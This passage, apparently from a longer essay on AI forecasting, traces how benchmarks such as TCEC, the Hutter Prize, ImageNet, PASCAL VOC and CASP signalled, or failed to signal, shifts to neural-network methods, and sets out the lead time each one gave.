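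### Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish's own network

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so it never appeared on a public rating list. In early 2018 volunteers started a free version, Leela Chess Zero, and donated computer time for its practice games. That April Leela entered the lowest division of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading contest for chess programs. Its only win in 28 games came when the opponent crashed. In August it won that division. In February 2019 it lost the final to Stockfish 49.5–50.5, and in May it won the next final 53.5–46.5.

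This is an unusually clear case of a new method rising through a public contest. But people already knew from AlphaZero that the method worked, and the main question was whether volunteers could reproduce it.

Stockfish then adopted a neural network too. Its developers took a design from shogi programs in which a small network updates its calculations after each move instead of recomputing everything, so it runs quickly on ordinary processors. In their tests in August 2020, the network added about 80 to 90 Elo points, again less than two years of normal progress. Stockfish kept its fast search and changed only how it evaluated positions, much as speech researchers had kept the hidden Markov model.

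Grace reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* that the best SSDF rating had meanwhile risen only slightly, from 3,529 in 2019 to 3,558 in July 2020. Someone who followed only that rating would have seen nothing unusual while the dominant method changed.

### Lead time

The field noticed the change in Go between March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee, and March 2017, when both finalists in Japan's yearly UEC Cup for Go programs used neural networks. It noticed the change in chess between Leela's victory in May 2019 and September 2020, when Stockfish released a version with a neural network.

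| | Go | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| First signal in matches against established programs | December 2014 | December 2017 |
| First signal on a public server or in a contest | November 2015, Facebook's program on KGS | August 2018, Leela's first TCEC division win |
| Date of notice | March 2016 to March 2017 | May 2019 to September 2020 |
| Lead time from the matches | About 1¼ to 2¼ years | About 1½ to 2¾ years |
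| Lead time from the server or contest | About 4 to 16 months | About 9 months to 2 years |

The Go record supports Christiano's expectation that a weaker version comes first, because the move-prediction networks had measurable scores more than a year before AlphaGo beat Lee. The chess record supports him less, because AlphaZero had no public results before it beat the champion. The best evidence for his view in chess is that Giraffe had existed for two years.

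A specialist without hindsight could have recognised the Go signal in December 2014. Clark and Storkey came close to describing AlphaGo's approach, and several of Maddison's co-authors later built AlphaGo. Guessing that the method would succeed within 15 months would have been much harder. In chess, the signal of December 2017 was easy to recognise despite the hardware dispute, because the same approach had just succeeded in Go. The long-running SSDF and CCRL lists gave no useful warning.

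## Text compression and the arrival of large language models

Language models learn by predicting text. Two contests have scored programs on that skill since 2006, more than a decade before the first large language models.

Matt Mahoney started the Large Text Compression Benchmark in May 2006. It ranks programs by how small they can make enwik9, a file containing the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia as it stood that March. The score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it, because otherwise someone could hide a copy of the text in the program. *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranked 215 programs in March 2026.

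The AI researcher Marcus Hutter launched the Hutter Prize in August 2006. It began with enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of the same text, and moved to the full billion in 2020. A program that beats the record by 3% earns 3% of the prize fund, which is now €500,000. Mahoney lets programs use any hardware, while the prize limits their running time and memory.

### Why Mahoney chose compression

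Mahoney (2006) argued in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that compressing text well is as hard as any other language problem in AI. For example, "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound almost the same, so a speech recogniser has to estimate which is more likely. A compressor needs the same estimate to give the likelier text a shorter code.

This knowledge covers both grammar and the world. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* page shows a Wikipedia passage about web documents with twelve words missing. A program could fill some gaps by copying nearby words. One gap comes before "types" and a list of two types, so filling it requires some idea of counting. Other gaps are easy only for someone who knows how web pages work.

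Mahoney also linked compression to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in a written conversation. A program that could calculate how likely people were to write any given text could give each answer as often as people would. It would find the probability of an answer by dividing the probability of the question and answer together by the probability of the question alone. If "What colour is the sky?" had a probability of 10 in a billion, and the question followed by "Blue" had 6 in a billion, the program should answer "Blue" 60% of the time.

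He expected programs to learn this from text, since people had tried for decades to write the knowledge in by hand and had failed. He called it an open question whether unlabelled text alone would be enough, but thought any knowledge you can test in words can probably be learned from words.

### Turning predictions into a smaller file

Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compressor by representing a whole text as one number between 0 and 1. Suppose the text is just the word "the". The coder starts with the full range and gives each possible first letter a share equal to its predicted probability. It keeps the share that belongs to "t", divides that among the possible second letters, and so on:

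| Letter | Predicted probability | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| t | 1/4 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| h, after "t" | 1/2 | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| e, after "th" | 1/2 | 0.5625 to 0.625 |

The final range is 1/16 wide, so four bits are enough to identify it. In binary, 0.5625 is 0.1001, so the coder writes 1001. A program that assigned equal probability to all 26 letters would need about 14 bits for the same word.

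To unpack the file, a second program makes the same predictions. Because 0.5625 falls in the share for "t", it writes "t" and continues with the next letter. Both programs can also learn as they go. After each letter they adjust their predictors in the same way, so the compressed file doesn't have to include what they have learned. But their predictions must match exactly. In *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks*, Bellard (2019) describes writing a special mathematics library so that different computers would get identical results.

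### Mixtures of small predictors

In 2006 the best compressors combined many simple predictors. One might look at the last two characters, another at the last five, and another at the current word. Each estimated the probability that the next bit would be a 1, and the program combined the estimates in three steps:

1. It turned each probability p into ln(p / (1 − p)), which is large when the predictor is confident.
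2. It multiplied each result by a weight and added them up.
3. It turned the total back into a probability.

For instance, if two predictors give 90% and 60% and have weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the total is 0.8 × 2.20 + 0.5 × 0.41 = 1.96, which converts to a probability of about 88%. When the next bit arrives, the program raises the weights of the predictors that helped.

This combining step is a very small neural network. In *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks*, Mahoney (2000) wrote that people had usually avoided neural networks in compression because they were too slow. An earlier network had needed days to learn from 10 to 20 kilobytes of text. His simpler design handled a similar amount in about two seconds. On *Alice in Wonderland*, the size of its output was within 4% of the best compressor's, and it ran about five times as fast.

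The leading programs therefore already contained neural networks when the contests began. But people still designed the predictors by hand, and the network only weighted their predictions. A later shift would have to come from a network that made the predictions itself.

### The record from 2006 to 2026

The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page shows the prize record falling by 10% in 14 months, from 18,324,887 bytes in March 2006 to 16,481,655 in May 2007. The record then took ten and a half years to fall another 7%, to 15,284,944 bytes in November 2017. The programmer Alexander Rhatushnyak won all four prizes on the 100-megabyte file.

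The choice of file explains part of this slowdown, since the best score on Mahoney's list for the full billion bytes fell by 10% between May 2007 and December 2017. The slowdown could also have meant that the old method was close to its limit.

Mahoney's dated notes show when neural networks started to make the predictions. The first were LSTMs, which read text in order and keep a running memory of it. Transformers came later and use attention, the technique from neural translation, to look back directly at earlier text.

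| Date | Program | Method | Total size, million bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | paq8h | Mixture | 148.0 |
| May 2007 | paq8hp12any | Mixture | 132.4 |
| November 2009 | durilca'kingsize | Hand-built predictor | 127.8 |
| November 2016 | cmix v12 | Mixture with an LSTM added | 121.9 |
| June 2017 | lstm-compress | LSTM alone | 175.9 |
| May 2019 | NNCP | LSTM alone | 125.8 |
| August 2019 | cmix v18 | Mixture with an LSTM | 115.9 |
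| November 2019 | NNCP | LSTM alone | 119.4 |
| January 2021 | NNCP v2 | Transformer | 114.4 |
| June 2021 | NNCP v3.1 | Transformer | 108.6 |
| October 2023 | NNCP v3.2 | Transformer | 107.3 |
| September 2024 | cmix v21 | Mixture with an LSTM | 108.2 |

The programmer Byron Knoll got two results with LSTMs that did not look like warnings of a paradigm shift. When he added an LSTM to his mixture cmix in 2016, the total fell by only 1%. Seven months later he released the LSTM on its own, and it did worse than the leading program of 2006.

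Fabrice Bellard's NNCP was much more promising. In May 2019 its total was 9.2 million bytes larger than the best mixture's, and by November the gap was 3.5 million. At that pace it would have caught up around March 2020, but it did not take the lead until January 2021, after Bellard had replaced the LSTM with a Transformer.

The first Transformer version took the lead without a discontinuity in the record. From November 2009 to August 2019, the best total had fallen by about 1.2 million bytes a year. The Transformer version beat the previous record by 1.5 million bytes, 17 months after it was set, which was slightly behind that trend. Three more versions followed within five months, and by June 2021 the record was about four years ahead of the trend. Measured against the faster progress since 2014, it was less than two years ahead.

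Other improvements had nothing to do with better predictions. The largest drop between two versions of cmix, 3.6% in August 2021, came after Knoll borrowed ideas from a prize entry that sorted Wikipedia's articles to put similar ones together. Cmix's result on the 100-megabyte file hardly changed. Someone watching only the main score could easily have mistaken the drop for a breakthrough.

In March 2026 NNCP was still first, but cmix was only 0.9% behind. Seven of the top ten programs were mixtures, and the other three were pure neural networks. Large neural networks had become the standard way to predict text almost everywhere else.

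The scores also reached an apparent human level without any sign of human ability. In the 1950s Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter in English text and estimated that it contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney thought the figure was about 1, plus roughly a quarter of a bit for capitals and punctuation. In September 2014 cmix went below 1 bit per character on enwik9, although the program couldn't hold a conversation. Wikipedia's formatting codes are easier to predict than ordinary English, and Mahoney had noted that nobody had measured how well people could predict enwik9.

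### Why the prize missed the shift

The Hutter Prize rules exclude large neural networks. They limit memory to 10 gigabytes, ban graphics processors, and set a time limit that depends on the computer's speed. On one official test machine, the limit is about 49 hours. NNCP's best version needed 67 hours to compress the file, even with a powerful graphics card.

The size of the program matters even more. The prize record is about 111 million bytes, so a trained network larger than that can't win, even if it predicts every character perfectly. If each of the network's internal numbers takes two bytes, the limit is about 55 million numbers. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019.

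NNCP avoids this problem by starting untrained and learning from the file while compressing it. However, it can learn only from that one gigabyte, whereas large language models become useful by learning from far more text. The contest therefore removes much of the new method's advantage, which probably explains why the results of NNCP and cmix are so close.

A network trained on the whole internet has probably seen the test text, so its score may partly reflect memory. The rule that counts the network's size stops entrants from benefiting from this. The organisers also argue that Wikipedia contains enough knowledge for a clever program to learn what it needs from the file itself.

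A later essay, *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, calls the size rule elegant but argues that it has made the contest practically irrelevant. It calculates that a model one terabyte larger than its rival, saving an extra 0.01 bits per byte, would need to compress 800 terabytes of text to make up for the extra size. The essay suggests letting models train on everything available and then testing them on future changes to Wikipedia. No model could have memorised those changes, so the size rule would be unnecessary.

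In 2006, Mahoney wanted to relax the limits on computing power as machines improved, and the rules of his own list did allow NNCP to take the lead. But he wanted to keep limiting the amount of text. One gigabyte is roughly the amount of language a person takes in over a lifetime, and he feared that with much more text, programs would count phrases instead of learning grammar and meaning. He was mostly wrong, since language models trained on far more text learned a great deal of both.

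### Academic scores on the same file

Academic researchers also used enwik8, but under different rules. They normally trained a network on the first 90 million characters, going through them many times, and scored its predictions on the last 5 million without counting the network's size.

Under these rules, LSTMs typically scored about 1.25 bits per character. In August 2018, Rami Al-Rfou and colleagues at Google reached 1.06 with a 64-layer Transformer. In January 2019, Zihang Dai and colleagues reached 0.99 with another Transformer. Stored at two bytes each, its 277 million parameters would take up more than five times as much space as the file it was predicting.

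Two months later, Bellard tested both kinds of network as compressors and got the opposite ranking:

| Program | 100-megabyte file, million bytes | One-gigabyte file, million bytes |
|---|---|---|
| cmix v17 | 14.9 | 116.4 |
| LSTM | 16.9 | 128.3 |
| Transformer | 18.1 | 130.4 |

Bellard found that his Transformer learned more slowly than the LSTM but ended up predicting about as well or better. A compressor sees the text only once, and every poor prediction at the beginning makes the output larger, so slow learning hurts compression a lot. In the table, the Transformer's output was 7% larger than the LSTM's on the small file but less than 2% larger on the big one. The narrowing gap hinted at the Transformer's later success, since with still more text it might well have compressed better than the LSTM.

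Researchers later returned to the contest files with much larger models. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, combined arithmetic coding with existing language models, including DeepMind's Chinchilla. The largest Chinchilla model reduced enwik9 to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 10.7% for NNCP. But that figure excludes the model, which takes up about 140 gigabytes. The model's training text also included Wikipedia, so 8.3% probably overstates how well it would predict unfamiliar text. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) still uses enwik8 and enwik9 to test language models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.

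### Lead time

Mahoney chose the measure well. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that developers minimise the same quantity when they train a language model. Mahoney had already explained in 2006 why a program that predicted text well enough could answer questions.

The contests gave much less warning than the measure could have. Bellard wrote in March 2019 that Transformers performed best on language-modelling benchmarks. A year later, Xipeng Qiu and colleagues wrote in a review that pretrained models had brought language processing into a new era. The field therefore noticed the shift between March 2019 and March 2020.

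| | Academic scores on enwik8 | Mahoney's list | Hutter Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | August 2018 | November 2019 | None |
| Date of notice | March 2019 to March 2020 | March 2019 to March 2020 | March 2019 to March 2020 |
| Lead time | About 7 to 19 months | Between 8 months late and 4 months early | None |

In 2018 one kind of neural network overtook another, so the academic signal is narrower than it looks. It pointed to the design behind large language models, but not to the broader rise of neural networks, which were already common in language research.

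A specialist could have recognised the academic signal in 2018, since the Transformer's lead was large and the test was familiar. A careful reader of Mahoney's list in November 2019 could have predicted that a neural network would soon take first place, but nothing in the ranking suggested that such networks would soon write essays or answer questions. Someone who followed only the prize would have seen improved mixtures win every award up to September 2024, nearly two years after the release of ChatGPT.

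## Image recognition and protein structure prediction

It took more than 14 years for a neural network to lead Mahoney's compression list. A neural network won the ImageNet contest in only its third year. CASP, the protein structure contest, has a much longer record, including a plateau of about ten years on the hardest proteins.

### The PASCAL VOC plateau

The yearly PASCAL VOC contest started in 2005, before ImageNet's. In its detection task, programs had to find 20 kinds of object, such as buses, cats and chairs, in ordinary photographs and draw a box around each object. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. A 20-by-20-pixel box around a 10-by-10-pixel object shares 100 of 400 pixels, or 25%, so it fails even though it contains the whole object. The score, called mean average precision, is high when a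 program finds most of the objects with few false detections. The maximum is 100%.

The winning score rose from 17% in 2007 to 37% in 2010 and 41% in 2011, then stayed at 41% in 2012, the contest's last year. The leading programs relied on hand-designed features, mostly counts of edge directions in small blocks of the image. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes progress from 2010 to 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining variants of successful methods. An earlier version of the paper adds that each extra kind of feature helped less than the one before.

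This plateau was much harder to see at the time, because by late 2012 scores had been flat for only one year. Girshick and colleagues called it a plateau a year later, when they already had a replacement, R-CNN. It picked out about 2,000 regions of each image and used a neural network to describe them. R-CNN eventually scored 53%, which was 12 points above the old record. That is two years of progress at the 2007 to 2011 pace, and at least two years had passed since the score first reached 41%. The discontinuity is therefore about zero, as it was for AlphaGo on the handicap record.

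The network itself made a large difference, though. On the 2010 test, R-CNN scored 53.7%, while an older program that picked out regions the same way scored 35.1%.

### ImageNet, 2010 to 2012

The ImageNet contest gave programs about 1.2 million labelled photographs to learn from and asked them to name the object in new ones, choosing from 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and the error rate is the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, list these results:

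| Year | Winner | Winning error rate | Best entry with hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, from Toronto | 16.4% | 26.2% |

The old method seems to have stalled in 2012. The Xerox team, which had won in 2011 with 25.8% error, got 27.1% with a new entry, though the organisers changed 90 of the categories that year, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The stall gave no advance warning of AlexNet because it appeared in the same results as AlexNet's win.

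The error rate had fallen by 2.4 points in the previous year, and AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4. At the previous year's rate, that drop would have taken almost four years instead of one, so AlexNet was a discontinuity of about three years.

*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one in 2012. Deep learning therefore went from no entries to first place in one year, which counts against Christiano's view on this benchmark.

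PASCAL VOC couldn't have given an earlier warning in its existing form, because its main training set had only 11,540 images in 2012. Girshick and colleagues point out that this was too few to train a large network. They trained theirs on ImageNet first and then fine-tuned it on the VOC images, and the fine-tuning alone added eight points to its score.

### Contests that neural networks had already won

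Weaker versions existed elsewhere. In 2009 Alex Graves, who had studied under the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, won three handwriting recognition contests, in French, Arabic and Farsi, with an LSTM, the kind of network that Knoll later added to his text compressor. Schmidhuber writes in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013) that, to his knowledge, no deep learning system had won an official contest of this kind before.

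His group then switched to convolutional networks for images, which look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. AlexNet was also a convolutional network. *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images* lists four of the group's wins between May 2011 and September 2012, in contests on Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, outlining structures in images, and detecting dividing cells in tissue samples.

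The traffic sign contest of August 2011 was probably the best warning. The network misclassified 0.56% of the signs, about a third of the best error rate anyone else had achieved, and it did better than people. Recognising traffic signs in photographs is also closer to ImageNet's task than recognising handwriting is. But traffic signs are flat, come in a limited number of designs and are meant to be easy to tell apart, so success with them didn't show that a network could recognise a thousand kinds of object.

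### Who drew the conclusion

In February 2012, eight months before the ImageNet result, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber wrote in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* that traditional methods couldn't match people at recognising digits or traffic signs, but that their own networks could.

Agreement that early from outside the group is harder to find. The closest rival on traffic signs came from New York University, according to The Kurzweil Library's *How bio-inspired deep learning keeps winning competitions*. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, worked there, so the team needed little convincing. The same is true of Geoffrey Hinton's team at Toronto, which built AlexNet. Schmidhuber wrote that industry had shown enormous interest since 2011, but he was writing later and had a stake in the claim.

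The ImageNet entries are better evidence of what most vision researchers believed. A year after the traffic sign result, five of the six teams that Russakovsky and colleagues list for 2012 still used hand-designed features. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio later wrote that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 contest. An interview reprinted in KDnuggets' *How Deep Learning Keeps Winning Competitions* (2012) shows that the New York Times mentioned the traffic sign win in November 2012. That was 15 months after the win, and AlexNet had already won the ImageNet contest.

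Researchers had some reason to ignore the small contests. Convolutional networks had been popular in the 1990s, including for finding faces, and then lost ground to simpler methods. Another win on small images could easily have looked like a repeat. As with TIMIT in speech recognition, the shift appeared first on small tasks, but only people who already worked on neural networks seem to have acted on those results.

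Even AlexNet's win didn't settle the matter immediately. Girshick and colleagues say that researchers at the contest's workshop "vigorously debated" the result, and that the main question was whether it would carry over to detecting objects on PASCAL VOC. But in the next contest, at the end of 2013, the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks. The number of teams also jumped to 24, more than the 21 in the first three years combined.

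*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives winning error rates of 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, both below a trained person's rate of about 5%. The organisers retired the classification task in 2017.

### How CASP works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can measure the shape, but this is often slow and expensive. CASP tests how well programs can predict it from the sequence of amino acids. CASP (2026) describes the procedure for this year's contest, the 17th:

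1. From spring until the end of July, laboratories told the organisers about structures they were about to determine, and the organisers published only the sequences.
2. Teams submitted their predicted structures by the end of August.
3. When the measured structures became available, independent assessors compared them with the predictions. Assessors may not compete in the part they judge.
4. The organisers scheduled the results for the end of November, just before a conference.

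The usual score is GDT_TS (GDT for short), which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and finds the share of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) GDT is the average of the four shares. If they are 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the score is 60. A random structure typically gets 20 to 30. A score above 50 usually means the overall shape is right, and one above 75 means many of the details are too.

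Some targets resemble proteins with known structures, which a program can use as templates. The hard targets, which CASP used to classify as free modelling, have new shapes and no useful template.

### The plateau and the rise of 2014 and 2016

Scores on the hard targets were almost flat for about ten years before 2012. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist, described this plateau in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, a blog post he wrote soon after competing in the 2018 contest. He credits the end of the plateau to co-evolution methods, which infer a protein's shape from its relatives in other species.

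If two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one may disrupt the fit, and a matching mutation in the other can restore it. Over millions of years, such pairs tend to change together. A program can line up the sequences of many related proteins, find the positions that change together, and infer that they are close in space. With enough of these contacts, it can work out the protein's shape.

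AlQuraishi (2019) explains in *AlphaFold at CASP13* that researchers had developed the basic mathematics by 1999, but that the method often needs 100,000 to a million related sequences. It became practical when the sequence databases grew. The best score on hard targets rose only slightly in 2014, because most of those targets had too few known relatives, but it rose a lot in 2016.

Meanwhile, Jinbo Xu's group and others had started using deep neural networks to predict contacts. A network could process the whole table of possible contacts at once and identify which combinations were plausible. In 2016, this greatly improved contact predictions, which CASP scored separately from overall structures. But the team with the best overall structures that year made little use of deep learning.

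### AlphaFold, 2018 and 2020

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, with AlphaFold. Its network used co-evolution data to predict distances instead of just contacts. For each pair of amino acids, it gave a probability for each range of distances, such as 10% for 4 to 4.5 ångströms. AlphaFold turned these probabilities into a formula that scored any shape of the protein, then adjusted the shape step by step to improve the score. Xu had published a similar method for predicting distances a few weeks before the results, but that method used only the mean and spread of each set of probabilities.

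AlQuraishi called AlphaFold's 2018 result "two CASPs in one", or more exactly about 1.8, counting the average gain per contest from 2012 to 2016 as one CASP of progress. The second-best team in 2018 improved on the 2016 record by almost exactly that much, and AlphaFold added nearly the same again. The contests are two years apart, so AlphaFold made about 3.6 years of progress in two, a discontinuity of only 1.6 years.

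As AlQuraishi warned, this figure depends heavily on the baseline, which averages the small gain of 2014 and the large one of 2016. He noted that the 2016 gain was about as large as AlphaFold's in absolute terms, so 2018 was worth roughly one CASP compared with 2016 alone. Compared with the ten flat years before 2012, it would be worth decades. The 2016 gain produced "few if any headlines", and he thought an academic team with AlphaFold's result wouldn't have made the news either.

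AlQuraishi also extrapolated the new trend to average scores of about 85 on hard targets in two more contests, which he thought would arguably solve the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape. He doubted that the trend would continue without new ideas. But at the next contest, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, as he reported in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. On some of those 88, it scored almost 90, while the next-best method scored around 20, which is useless. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, AlQuraishi hadn't expected such results until the end of the decade, even after seeing the first AlphaFold. His trend line was a better guide than his expectations, although it didn't cover the fine details that AlphaFold 2 also got right.

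### Does the 2016 rise count as a first signal?

The 2016 rise in GDT can reasonably be considered an early warning, because it came from co-evolution data, which AlphaFold also depended on. It also showed that the plateau was over. However, readers couldn't have predicted from it that neural networks would take over, since the leading team hardly used them. In the GDT record alone, the first sign of that change is AlphaFold itself, in December 2018.

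The separate contact scores of 2016 do count as a warning, because they showed neural networks beating other methods on a step that everyone already considered important for the full task. The assessors of those predictions recognised this in their 2018 report, subtitled "co-evolution and deep learning coming of age". Both parts of AlphaFold's approach were therefore in CASP's published results before DeepMind took part. This fits Christiano's expectation much better than ImageNet does.

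### CASP since AlphaFold

By the 2022 contest, "everyone is using AlphaFold", the computational biologist Yang Zhang told Nature (*After AlphaFold*). Accuracy on complexes of several proteins rose sharply that year, but the organisers think the 2024 results suggest a new plateau.

That plateau has two causes. For single, compact proteins, scores are close to the maximum. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the problem nearly solved, because at least one team found the right overall shape for every target. On other tasks, deep learning still scores far below the maximum. CASP describes antibodies bound to their targets as a major area of failure, and says that deep learning was usually no better than older methods on RNA and DNA structures in 2024. The 2026 contest concentrated on such weaknesses.

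Its results came out in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Its program, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks the best structure. This looks more like a refinement of the current method than a new one, much as the last PASCAL VOC winners combined existing features. But rankings only compare the teams with each other, so they can't show whether accuracy on immune complexes has started to rise again.

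### What blind targets and a fixed calendar add

A jump in scores is easier to trust when the targets are blind, because the answers can't have been in the training data. This was the case when AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90 where others scored 20, whereas language models tested on Wikipedia may have been trained on the test text.

A plateau is easier to trust when a benchmark collects results on a fixed schedule. Researchers usually publish when they have an improvement, so a period without new published records could mean that they failed or that they stopped trying. CASP collects predictions every two years from everyone who enters, including teams that have made no progress. Its ten years of flat results are therefore much better evidence of a stalled method than PASCAL VOC's one flat year.

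CASP's main disadvantage is delay, because a method that starts to work just after one contest may not appear in the scores for almost two years. The targets also change between contests, and a harder set can hide an improvement. Where they can, the assessors reduce the problem of changing targets by applying the previous contest's criteria as well as new ones.

CASP also needs steady funding to keep its regular schedule. According to a forum post by boboviz (2025), the news site STAT reported in July 2025 that Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold became famous through CASP, would make a one-time gift to keep the contest going for about 12 months.

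### Lead time

In image recognition, the field noticed the change between December 2013, when most ImageNet entries used deep networks, and September 2014, when Russakovsky and colleagues described 2012 as a turning point. In protein structure prediction, the field noticed between December 2018, when AlQuraishi reported that deep learning was already widespread among entrants, and December 2020, when AlphaFold 2 left little doubt.

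| Benchmark | First signal | Date of notice | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign contest | August 2011 | December 2013 to September 2014 | About 2¼ to 3 years |
| ImageNet | October 2012 | December 2013 to September 2014 | About 1¼ to 2 years |
| PASCAL VOC | November 2013 | December 2013 to September 2014 | About 1 to 10 months |
| CASP, contact predictions | December 2016 | December 2018 to December 2020 | About 2 to 4 years |
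| CASP, GDT on hard targets | December 2018 | December 2018 to December 2020 | Up to 2 years |

Anyone choosing the longest-running benchmark would have picked PASCAL VOC, which gave almost no warning. A reader without hindsight could have recognised the ImageNet signal in October 2012 because the margin was so large. The traffic sign result was much easier to dismiss, and nearly everyone outside the neural network groups seems to have dismissed it. In protein prediction, a specialist could have recognised the signal in the 2016 contact scores, as the assessors did. Someone who followed only GDT would have known by then that progress had restarted, but not that neural networks would soon lead it.

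## How benchmark records hide a shift or raise a false alarm

A benchmark can fail to show a shift because it measures the wrong step, as GDT did in 2016, but there are other causes too. It's also easy to read benchmark results as signs of a shift that isn't coming.

### The old method has had years of tuning

Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that speech researchers were suppressing new ideas by keeping only what lowered the error rate. They had tuned the leading recognisers for years, until each part suited the others. For example, a recogniser has to weigh its sound scores against its language model, and engineers pick the weight that works best with Gaussian mixtures. A neural network's scores are spread differently, so the old weight no longer fits. Bourlard compared this situation to a local minimum, where every small change raises the error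 rate even though a larger change could lower it. He concluded that almost any sufficiently new method would make recognition worse at first.

In one of his examples of eventual success, the error rate first rose to 130%. This is possible because added words count as errors. If someone says ten words and the program writes thirteen wrong ones, that counts as thirteen errors, ten for wrong words and three for added ones.

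Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) published a longer paper under the same title, and the journal printed replies in the same issue, including those by Flanagan (1996) and by Mariani, Gauvain and Lamel (1996). Gauvain and Lamel worked at LIMSI, a French laboratory with good reason to value tuning. Its system had the lowest error rate in the main test of 1993, according to *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1994). Bourlard and Morgan had a stake too, because they had spent years developing neural recognisers.

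Researchers could use Bourlard's argument to excuse any failure, because bad methods also raise the error rate. To tell a promising method from a bad one, a reader needs a comparison in which the old and new methods use the same training data and the rest of the system is unchanged, as in the 2011 Switchboard experiment.

A tie can also be informative if the new method is simpler. *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC* (Fernández, Graves and Schmidhuber, April 2008) reported an error rate of 24.6% with a single recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. This was statistically level with the best published results, which needed a combination of classifiers. A chart of records would leave it out, although it came 20 months before the Toronto group's deep network. It would still be a weak first signal, because a good neural result on TIMIT was nothing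 new. Robinson and Fallside had tried the same general approach 18 years earlier in *Phoneme Recognition from the TIMIT Database Using Recurrent Error Propagation Networks* (1990).

### The series ends, or the task gets harder

A chart looks flat if its last point is several years old and the reader assumes it runs up to the present, as Fortner did with the telephone speech tests. Organisers often stop a test because scores are close to the maximum or the money has run out, and neither is evidence about the method. On a real plateau, new entries keep arriving but fail to beat the record. A reader can distinguish the two by checking the date of the last point and looking for results from newer systems on the old test.

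Moving to a harder task can also hide progress. In 1952, Bell Labs built a machine that recognised spoken digits with 97 or 98% accuracy. Nelson Morgan, Bourlard's co-author, joked in a 2013 talk recorded by SuperLectures that every commercial system since then has reported about the same accuracy. The 1952 machine had an easier task, because it worked in a quiet laboratory for one speaker, and engineers tuned its circuits to that speaker's voice. Running a current system on the old recordings would show the progress since then.

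### The rules exclude what the new method needs

The Hutter Prize's limits on memory and program size kept large neural networks out. A rule in a speech recognition contest had a subtler effect. Morgan recalled that the contest, held around 2000, was meant to set a standard for recognising speech from mobile phones. The phone would turn the sound into a set of numbers, and a computer elsewhere would use them to recognise the words. Entrants could change how the phone produced the numbers, but they had to keep the computer's hidden Markov model and Gaussian mixtures.

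Hynek Hermansky, Dan Ellis and their colleagues found a way to use a neural network anyway, by training it to recognise speech sounds and giving its outputs to the Gaussian mixtures as if they were measurements of the sound. This became known as the tandem approach. Morgan said it also had a social advantage, because his group could offer other teams new features to try instead of having to persuade them to replace a whole recogniser.

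In the lecture slides *(Deep) Neural Networks*, Renals (2013) says that such features reduce word error rate by 10 to 15%. The slides also reproduce a 2005 article in which Morgan and others say that their features significantly improved a system in NIST's 2004 telephone test. Neural networks were therefore already helping in the last official telephone test, five years before the Toronto result, but anyone counting entries by method would have listed that system under Gaussian mixtures.

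This doesn't mean the shift had already happened, since the network only supplied extra input to the old method. But neural networks also entered translation as one component of a phrase-based system, so a new method that keeps appearing inside the old one is worth watching. Finding it requires reading the system descriptions as well as the ranking. It also helps to check which resource the new method uses most, whether the rules limit that resource, and how the method scores outside the contest.

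### Everyone works on the same benchmarks

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe how benchmarks came to dominate AI research. After funding fell in the 1980s, the US government steered the field towards tasks on which it could measure progress. Shared scores showed who had improved on what, and newcomers could contribute quickly. But Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks also made the field conservative, because work that doesn't soon raise a score is hard to justify. They think benchmarking now gives researchers little reason to explore anything except larger deep learning models.

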